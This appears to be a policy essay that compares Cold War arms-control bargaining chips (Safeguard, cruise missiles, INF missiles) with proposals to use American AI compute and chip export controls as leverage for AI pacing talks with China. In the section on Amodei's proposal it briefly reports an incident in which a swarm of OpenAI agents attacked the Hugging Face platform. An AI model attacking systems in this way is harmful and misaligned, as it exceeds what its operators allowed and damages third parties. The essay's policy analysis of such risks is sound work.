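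The United States therefore no longer needed a third and fourth site to get a limit on defenses, but it could still use them to seek limits on offensive missiles, which the Soviets were less willing to accept. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviets formally proposed in December 1970 to conclude a treaty on defenses first, which would have left them free to continue modernizing their missiles. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking the two subjects. In May 1971 the Soviets agreed to negotiate a freeze on offensive missiles at the same time, the concession most likely to have resulted from Safeguard.

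The United States lost little by giving up the system. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles from a large Soviet attack than no defense would. They still recommended going ahead, because Safeguard could influence the Soviet position. In August, according to Burr, Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for defending missile sites.

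Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, gives the limits on land-based intercontinental missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and notes that both could still improve their missiles and add warheads. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. A 1974 protocol cut each country to one site, and Congress soon closed the American one.

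### What the Soviets thought of Safeguard

In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on missile defenses when President Lyndon Johnson raised the idea at Glassboro, New Jersey. By the first round of SALT, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was telling the Americans that such defenses were destabilizing, and his delegation expressed concern about the American Safeguard system. The Soviet position changed as the United States moved from research to deployment, which suggests that the American program influenced it.

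The Soviets also had doubts about their own system. In August 1970 the CIA reported that they had greatly scaled back the defense of Moscow, probably because they realized that an attacker could overwhelm it. They might therefore have accepted limits even if the Senate had stopped Safeguard. In the earlier model's terms, the harm they suffered from the limit (L) was small, so a modest threat was enough.

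This evidence is weaker than the Japanese navy's private messages in 1921, because it consists of what Soviet officials told Americans and what American analysts inferred. Stronger evidence would be Politburo papers showing how many Safeguard sites Soviet leaders expected the Americans to build. Those leaders had reason to doubt that all twelve would be built. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, a set of American talking points, conceded that the full system could not pass Congress "under any circumstances" and that even four sites won support mainly as a bargaining chip.

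Safeguard probably helped Nixon get the freeze on offensive launchers but was less important to the limit on missile defenses, which the Soviets had accepted two years earlier. The freeze was worth less than it first appeared, because the Soviets soon replaced many of their missiles with larger ones.

### The cruise missile that the United States kept

Within a month of the Moscow signing, Laird asked for money to develop a long-range submarine-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. In *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, Huisken (1980) finds that neither Laird nor his head of research had a clear military case for it. Laird wanted to show the Soviets that the United States would match their buildup. The Soviets had also refused to discuss their own naval cruise missiles in SALT, and American officials concluded that they would keep refusing until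 the United States had something similar.

Many in the Navy expected the cruise missile program to be short-lived. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, reports that in June 1972 a captain on the naval staff called Walter Locke, the officer running the program, and hinted that Locke should spend the money on work the Navy could use after the missile was canceled. According to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, Kissinger wrote twice to William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, in the summer of 1973 to stress the missile's value as a bargaining chip. In late 1974 a Pentagon analyst could still find no strong reason to deploy the submarine version, apart from SALT and the trouble it would cause Soviet air defenses.

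By then the Soviets had begun to take the missile seriously. On 30 May 1974 their armed forces newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, concluded that the American plans were "by no means just talk". Huisken suggests that until then the Soviets had seen the missile as a bargaining chip and refused to respond. This is a tentative inference from one article, but it fits the timing of Soviet diplomacy, which was inflexible in July 1974 and more accommodating by October.

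In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Soviets dropped their demand to count American nuclear aircraft in and around Europe. They thought the agreement also covered cruise missiles launched from bombers, but the Americans said it covered only ballistic ones. Huisken sides with the Soviets, because the United States was not even developing a long-range ballistic missile for bombers. The dispute delayed a treaty, and the delay allowed support for the cruise missile to grow.

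The best chance to trade the Tomahawk cruise missile came in January 1976, when Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was negotiating with the Soviets. Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, described the proposed terms in his memoir. The United States would keep Tomahawks off submarines and put only ten on each of ten cruisers. In return, the Soviets would reduce their throw-weight, the total load their missiles could carry.

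The minutes of the National Security Council (1976) show Holloway standing in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the 21 January meeting. By his account, everyone else favored the deal, but he told Ford that the chiefs would oppose it and would have to say so to Congress if it came up for ratification. Ford was upset but would not overrule them. Holloway may have exaggerated how suddenly this happened, because the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show that Ford already planned to consult him during Kissinger's talks. His account still shows how a weapon's supporters can block a trade without a vote in Congress.

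The armed forces had mixed views of the missile. The Air Force wanted to limit the range of its version to protect the new B-1 bomber, according to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. Engel writes that admirals who commanded aircraft carriers feared it would compete with their planes. The Navy's surface officers mainly wanted a missile to sink ships, and they used the nuclear program to pay for much of that missile's development. Clements and other civilian officials repeatedly overruled the services to keep the program going.

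The missile's supporters also kept finding new uses for it. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger complains that James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, wanted it to strike Murmansk if the Soviets invaded northern Norway. An aide replied that an existing submarine missile could do that. European allies became interested in a land-based version, and when President Jimmy Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977, the Air Force needed cruise missiles to keep its old bombers useful. In July 1977 the Navy planned to buy 1,200 missiles, and by August 1981 it planned to buy 3,994. Kissinger's terms would have limited it to 100 Tomahawks at sea.

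The missile had therefore become worth more to the United States than what the Soviets were offering for it. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved, the United States accepted only a temporary ban on deploying sea-based and ground-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers. By then the Soviets were building their own cruise missiles. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviets had tested a bomber-launched cruise missile over a distance of about 750 miles, and Huisken estimates that they had decided to develop one in 1975 or 1976.

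### Intermediate-range missiles in Europe

The cruise missile that survived SALT became a bargaining chip again in another negotiation. In 1977 the Soviets began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and by the end of 1979 they had about 140 launchers. On 12 December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983 while offering to negotiate limits. It planned to deploy 464 ground-launched cruise missiles descended from Laird's program and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

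NATO's offer gave the Soviets a choice much like the one Hughes gave Japan, except that the American weapons were not yet in place. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their comparable missiles. Maurer compares the proposal with Hughes's offer because many people thought Reagan expected a refusal. The Soviets refused to give up missiles already in service in exchange for missiles that might never be deployed.

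The Soviets had reason to wait, because large protests in Western Europe had made it uncertain whether governments there would accept the American missiles. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise that would have allowed some missiles on each side but no Pershing IIs. Both governments rejected it.

The first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to go ahead with deployment, and the next day the Soviets walked out of the talks. In response to the deployment, they also moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They continued to deploy SS-20s, and had about 400 by the time of the treaty.

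Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to eliminating these missiles from Europe, but Gorbachev would not settle unless Reagan also limited his research on missile defense in space. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 the following May. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

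### Deployment or Gorbachev

The timing and terms of the 1987 treaty support the case for deployment. The Soviets rejected eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when the United States had none in Europe, and agreed to it in 1987, when the United States had several hundred there. Both countries gave up the same class of weapon. In his memoirs, Gorbachev criticized his predecessors for deploying the SS-20 and treated the Pershing II as a serious threat. He might have reduced the SS-20 force without a treaty to save money, but he would have had less reason to eliminate it.

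The case that Gorbachev's own change of policy explains the agreement is also strong. His predecessors faced the same American missiles for more than a year and did not accept the zero option. He agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did and to let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases, which earlier leaders had refused to do. In December 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet forces in Europe without any American cuts in return, so he was willing to disarm for reasons other than American leverage.

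Gorbachev's arrival therefore explains the timing of the treaty better than the deployment does, though his two predecessors were ill and in power too briefly to be a good test. The deployment better explains why the treaty set a limit of zero on both sides. The missiles alone probably would not have produced the agreement, and NATO could not have known in 1979 that a leader like Gorbachev would take power while the missiles were in Europe.

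The American missiles given up under the 1987 treaty were already finished and in service, which also seems to contradict the earlier worked example, in which an owner becomes less willing to give up a weapon as it nears completion. NATO was willing to trade the missiles after paying for them because their value to the alliance was low. The United States could cover most of the same targets with aircraft and submarine missiles, and many Europeans wanted the new missiles gone.

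### The debate over bargaining chips

The practice was already controversial when Bresler and Gray examined it in *The bargaining chip and SALT* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1977). Critics complained that the United States built these weapons to trade them and then kept them. Their best example besides the cruise missile was MIRV, a technology that let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how quickly the Soviets could build their own. The Soviets tested one in August 1973. The 1974 Vladivostok agreement allowed each side 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads.

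Critics also saw a conflict between using bargaining chips and insisting on equality, which Congress had required in 1972 for future agreements. If one country builds a new weapon and will accept only equal limits on it, its rival has a reason to build the same weapon before settling. The two countries can then reach equality with more weapons than they had at the start. The Vladivostok ceilings partly fit this criticism. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Americans had about 2,200 missile launchers and bombers in 1972 and the Soviets about 2,500, so a ceiling of 2,400 each allowed a combined force slightly larger than their 1972 total.

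Defenders replied that negotiators had little to offer if Congress canceled weapons first. In his memoirs, as excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger complained that opponents objected to every new weapon, some calling it unnecessary and others saying it would provoke the Soviets or endanger SALT. He listed five major weapons that the United States had canceled or delayed, though it had dropped one, the B-70 bomber, in 1962, years before SALT began. His argument is persuasive about Safeguard, because the Soviets would have had less reason to freeze their missiles if the Senate had already stopped Safeguard. It does not explain why the United States should keep a weapon once the other side offers concessions for giving it up.

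Other defenders said the cruise missile was worth having even if the United States never traded it. In a 1977 passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis estimated that the missile would force the Soviets to spend $10–15 billion on air defenses. Huisken thinks such American estimates were probably too high, because the Soviets were already improving their defenses against bombers. The argument also partly supports the critics, because officials were less likely to give up the missile if they believed it would be useful.

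The critics had the better case on MIRVs and the cruise missile, since the United States kept both and the Soviets copied them. Safeguard and the missiles in Europe are better evidence for the defenders, though the Soviets had other reasons to agree in both cases.

| Weapon | Did the Soviets believe the threat? | Did the United States give it up? | Did the Soviets build in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
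| Safeguard | Partly; it worried their negotiators, but Congress was unlikely to fund all of it | Yes, except for one site that Congress soon closed | Unclear; they improved their offensive missiles but might have done so anyway |
| Long-range cruise missile | Probably from mid-1974 | No; it accepted only temporary limits in a treaty the Senate never approved | Yes; they were testing their own by 1979 |
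| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | They had reason to doubt it until deployment began in 1983 | Yes, under the 1987 treaty | Yes; they moved shorter-range missiles into Eastern Europe and kept adding SS-20s |

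## Who argues that AI computing capacity could buy negotiated limits

Some American writers on AI policy want the United States to negotiate limits on AI from a position of strength, much as Nixon and Kissinger hoped to do with missile defense. That strength would come from compute, the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. American companies have much more compute than Chinese ones, and the US government controls exports that could help China catch up.

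The limits under discussion mostly concern the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to "pace" automated AI development, including by slowing it down. They wrote that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks.

The proposals that followed contain three separate claims:

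- A larger American lead would win concessions from China.
- The United States could trade its control over chip exports for limits.
- A visible buildout of data centers would persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot win a race.

In the earlier model, a larger lead would raise H, the harm China expects without a deal. A convincing buildout would raise p, the chance that the threat becomes real. An offer of chips would lower L by making the limit less painful.

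### A longer lead

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the first claim most directly. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 6 August report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they argue that a larger lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and "greater leverage in international negotiations."

They estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundred times, which they expect would add several months to the lead. Preventing distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, could add about seven more months.

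They think the lead could exceed two years in the best case. If it starts at eight months and action against distillation adds seven, hardware controls would have to add more than nine months to exceed two years. The seven months is also an estimate from the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against distillation.

The Institute for Progress recommends using talks with China to develop shared guidelines and discuss how each country could verify what the other was doing, but it does not specify a concession the United States should seek by using its lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the proposals in similarly general terms, writing in *Import AI 468* that they would give countries, especially the United States, more options (Clark, 2026).

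A May 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations apparently went further, recommending narrow talks on AI safety combined with "maximum pressure," according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026). The article reportedly argued that tighter export controls would widen the gap, remove China's leverage and force Beijing to prioritize safety. It is unclear why a wider gap would make Beijing prioritize safety, since a government that has fallen behind may take more risks to catch up.

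Any such leverage would also be temporary. The Institute for Progress says training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At a tenfold rate, a country with a hundredth of the compute could match a given model about two years later, if it learned the same methods.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most widely discussed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in September. He argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its own successors and by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

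His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

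Amodei combines this with measures to hold China back. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorized distillation, and that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible." Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

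In this plan, the lead gives American companies room to slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, points out that Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. A country that uses eight months of its lead for safety work can no longer offer those months to a rival in bargaining.

Both Amodei and the Institute for Progress cite Cold War precedents. The institute points to American and Soviet cooperation on verifying nuclear agreements, and Amodei mentions the SALT talks. SALT is a mixed example because the United States traded away Safeguard but kept the cruise missile.

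### Control over chip exports

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib come closer to proposing an exchange in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026). They argue that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Export controls are the most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI, and relaxing them would be the most obvious concession.

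*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI research depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, and calls this "a significant source of leverage" for efforts at restraint. The leverage applies to anyone who needs the chips, including American companies, so governments could also use it to enforce a limit they had already agreed on.

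How much China would concede for access to the best chips depends partly on what it can already get, and an offer to sell them is worth less if Chinese companies can rent them abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China, but that the advantage is only tenfold in the compute each country can use. It attributes the smaller advantage to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and Chinese firms that rent American chips through cloud services. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

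Chinese demand also varies by chip. The United States allows licensed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own. This suggests that offering more H200s would win few concessions. Chinese companies' use of better chips abroad suggests that access to the best ones would win more, but those are the chips the United States least wants to sell.

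The first two claims therefore conflict. The United States would need to relax its controls to get a deal, but that would shrink the lead that was supposed to give it leverage. If it rules out relaxing them, it can threaten China with tighter controls but has little to offer in return. The United States faced the same problem with the cruise missile in the 1970s.

An exchange would also require trust. China would have to slow down in return for licenses that a later president could cancel, and the United States would have to deliver chips it could not easily take back if China sped up again. Releasing the chips in stages would reduce the American risk but would give China little reason to stop developing its own.

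### A buildout that China could see

The third claim is mostly implied. The Institute for Progress warns that opposition to data centers could leave the United States "in a worse position to negotiate" with its rivals. A supermajority of Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area, fourteen states were considering moratoriums, and New York had paused permits for the largest new facilities. Chinese officials can follow these disputes as easily as British and Japanese officials followed the votes in Congress in 1921, and they have similar reasons to doubt that the Americans will finish what they have planned.

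Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. His remark supports the idea that Chinese expectations matter, but it does not show that more American construction would change them.

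China also has the resources for a construction race. By the institute's figures, it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025. Chinese leaders therefore have less reason than Kato Tomosaburo had in 1919 to conclude that they cannot compete with American wealth, even if they expect to remain behind in chips for years.

Chinese policymakers may also have a different goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that they aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to reach artificial general intelligence, the broadly human-level AI that several American companies are pursuing. If he is right, the prospect of losing a race to build it would frighten them less than American writers assume. Military uses of AI could still worry them, as could a large American advantage in cyberattacks.

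### Arguments against bargaining through a lead

Pressure could make China more determined to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China has already responded to export controls by investing in its own chips. It can also restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and other high-tech products. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" for this reason, and that the American AI boom also depended on data center components from China.

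In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci thinks Amodei's case for export controls may be sound but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger." He would rather begin with the risks both countries face. He cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not examine political leaders, who often negotiate with governments they have denounced, as Reagan did with the Soviet Union.

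The lead that gives China a reason to accept a limit could also make the United States unwilling to grant one, because a country that is ahead may see little reason to stop. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." In the earlier model, a larger lead raises the value to the United States of continuing (V), so China would have to offer more in return.

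A version of this argument also favors restraint. *America First*, a Substack newsletter post, asks whether the United States could slow down on its own if it is the only country able to produce the most advanced models. If so, it could take time for safety work without bargaining for China's agreement. This is plausible if the delay is shorter than the American lead, but a longer delay would let China overtake the United States.

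Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's partly in return for the freeze on Pacific bases. Given Goldstein and Salib's premise, a pacing agreement that preserved the American lead would probably need to offer China a comparable benefit for remaining second. More chips could be that benefit, though they would also help China close the gap.

Other critics question who benefits from describing AI as a race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial contest and preparing to go public. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting companies regulate themselves. Karpf's criticism is a good reason for governments to set the rules, and a reason to check industry estimates of what tighter controls would achieve. It is weaker evidence against the leverage argument, which the Institute for Progress also makes.

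Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology rejects the idea that cooperation has to be bargained for, writing in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause with China on AI risks "is not a concession." If both governments feared losing control of AI enough to slow down anyway, neither would need leverage over the other, though they might still need an agreement to make sure neither was cheating. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, similarly urged both governments to share their concerns about loss of control and start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it expected no treaty.

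### Responses from China

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay, and the Russian outlet Sputnik relayed its coverage. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is.

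Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes another Global Times passage calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. These replies suggest that a public call to slow down while widening the lead will meet resistance. They are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in private, because a government that intended to bargain would also have reason to denounce the opening terms.

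Chinese officials were much warmer about talks between the two governments. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new AI dialogue an "important pathway" and said China wanted to continue exchanges through it, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted a central role in governing AI for the United Nations, where China would be less isolated than in bargaining with Washington alone.

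### What the two governments have done

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

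Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month. They agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to a separate channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

The Greek technology site InfoCom lists the summit's other results, including a recommendation for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and continued work on American complaints about rare earth shortages. The list does not include chips or compute. The White House also gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents it would cover.

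In the second week of November, Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Neither account mentions a formal session.

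On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power, one of the gaps the Institute for Progress had wanted closed. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who also led relations with Beijing, was therefore well placed to offer China relief from the rule in return for limits on AI, but his public remarks contain no such offer.

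Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the closest the two leaders came to a limit that autumn, but it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

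In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent presents the agreement as separate from the competition over AI and describes the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that values its lead for defense will demand large concessions in return for giving up any of it.

Reports of these talks through late November describe no offer by any government to trade compute, or access to chips, for limits on AI development, though either government could have raised the idea privately. They have already made a deal over a different export control. In 2025, according to NDTV, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return for lower American tariffs. That truce shows the two countries can trade relief from export restrictions for economic concessions, but neither had to slow the development of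 a technology it considered vital.

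## How data centers differ from battleships as things to trade

Companies own most of the largest data centers and pay for new ones without asking Congress for money, so an American president who offered to trade compute would be offering something the government mostly does not own. The Navy owned the battleships of 1921, so the government could scrap them without buying anyone out.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from about $640 billion forecast in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of this money is for AI and the data centers that run it.

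### Owners who profit without a race

A data center earns revenue whatever China builds, while a battleship earned nothing and its military value depended on what rival navies had. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39 percent to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

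This revenue makes the threat to build more credible but the offer to stop less credible. The ship in the earlier example cost 40 and was worth 30, and a deal was worth 15. Suppose a data center also costs 40 but is worth 50 to its owner. Finishing it is worthwhile from the first day, even without a rival. Giving it up for the deal is worthwhile only until it is 12.5 percent complete, compared with 62.5 percent for the ship.

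Even that figure assumes that the owner receives the 15. The government would get China's concessions while the company lost the data center, so the government would have to compensate the owners or force them to comply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws on an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison to make the related point that companies competing for an advantage may undervalue national interests.

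A limit on how companies use data centers would be easier to trade. If an agreement banned only the training of more powerful models, and the owner lost 10 of the 50 as a result, the owner would gain from a deal worth 15 at any stage of construction.

### Whether the companies will finish what they have planned

In 1921 the main doubt about the American program was whether Congress would keep funding it. The data center buildout depends on investors, electricity suppliers, and state and local governments, any of which can slow it, but no single vote could end it.

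Investors have become warier. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on a Thursday in October after reporting their results. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, though investors also worried about slower growth in its search business. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were spending more cash than their operations brought in, according to Business Standard, and Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

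The companies hardly changed their plans in response. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other firms, and Meta raised the low end of its range by the same amount. The plans will face a harder test in 2027, when Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest data center companies could reach $1.163 trillion, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They would need lenders or shareholders to cover the difference, much as the Navy needed another appropriation.

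Electricity is a more physical limit. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that data centers' power demand has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, and the American grid by only 2 percent. The comparison exaggerates the immediate shortage, because data centers took up only about 5 percent of the grid in 2025, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Growth of 19 percent on that base adds about 1 percent of the grid's total in a year, half of what the grid gains. If both rates continued, the yearly increase in data center demand would overtake the grid's growth around 2030, even if nobody else used more power.

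Individual projects can run into trouble much sooner. BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap* cites an estimate that builders had started only about 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026. Projects in Texas waited a median of 46 months for a grid connection, and large gas turbines took five to seven years to arrive. Some companies are installing their own generators. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines.

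Local opposition has also grown. In a September Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said they would not be comfortable with a data center opening in their area, according to KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026). The research project Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

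In the November midterm elections, Democrats won Republican-held governorships in five states with 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Texas alone has 22.8 percent, and its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

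Moratoriums had stopped very little construction before the elections. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums and found that they would probably delay three projects, totaling about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most did not cover the project's site or came too late to affect its permits. The audit left out a state-level pause in Texas. American data center capacity under construction had also risen by 48 percent between December and June.

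The audit is better evidence than the number of bans because it follows individual projects. But a statewide halt in Texas could affect far more capacity than all the local moratoriums the audit examined. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected tighter rules rather than broad bans, and thought some projects might move to other states.

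Chinese officials therefore have good reason to expect American companies to finish most of the data centers they have started, but less reason to expect them to build those they have only planned.

### Buildings that satellites can see and chips that wear out

A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship. The International Energy Agency uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, and the agency expects it to reach 50 when they are complete. By capacity, the sites are about a third finished, roughly as the American battleship program was when Hughes spoke. But they are already running AI systems, whereas a battleship could not fight when it was a third finished.

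Smaller data centers are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They are unsure about sites equivalent to 1,000 H100s and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

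AI chips also lose their value much faster than battleships did. The Washington treaty let a navy replace a capital ship after twenty years, while Scher and colleagues put the usual life of an AI chip at a few years. A country with more chips has to keep buying them to stay ahead. Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense system about three years before he signed the treaty limiting it. If talks over compute took that long, many of the chips in use at the start would be near the end of their useful lives when the talks ended.

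Better algorithms also reduce the value of a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of the same size could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Naval designers also learned to do more within a limit, as with the heavier guns of the Nelson and the Rodney, but their gains were much smaller.

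### What a limit would cover

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would limit the computation used to train a model, and the United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

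| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

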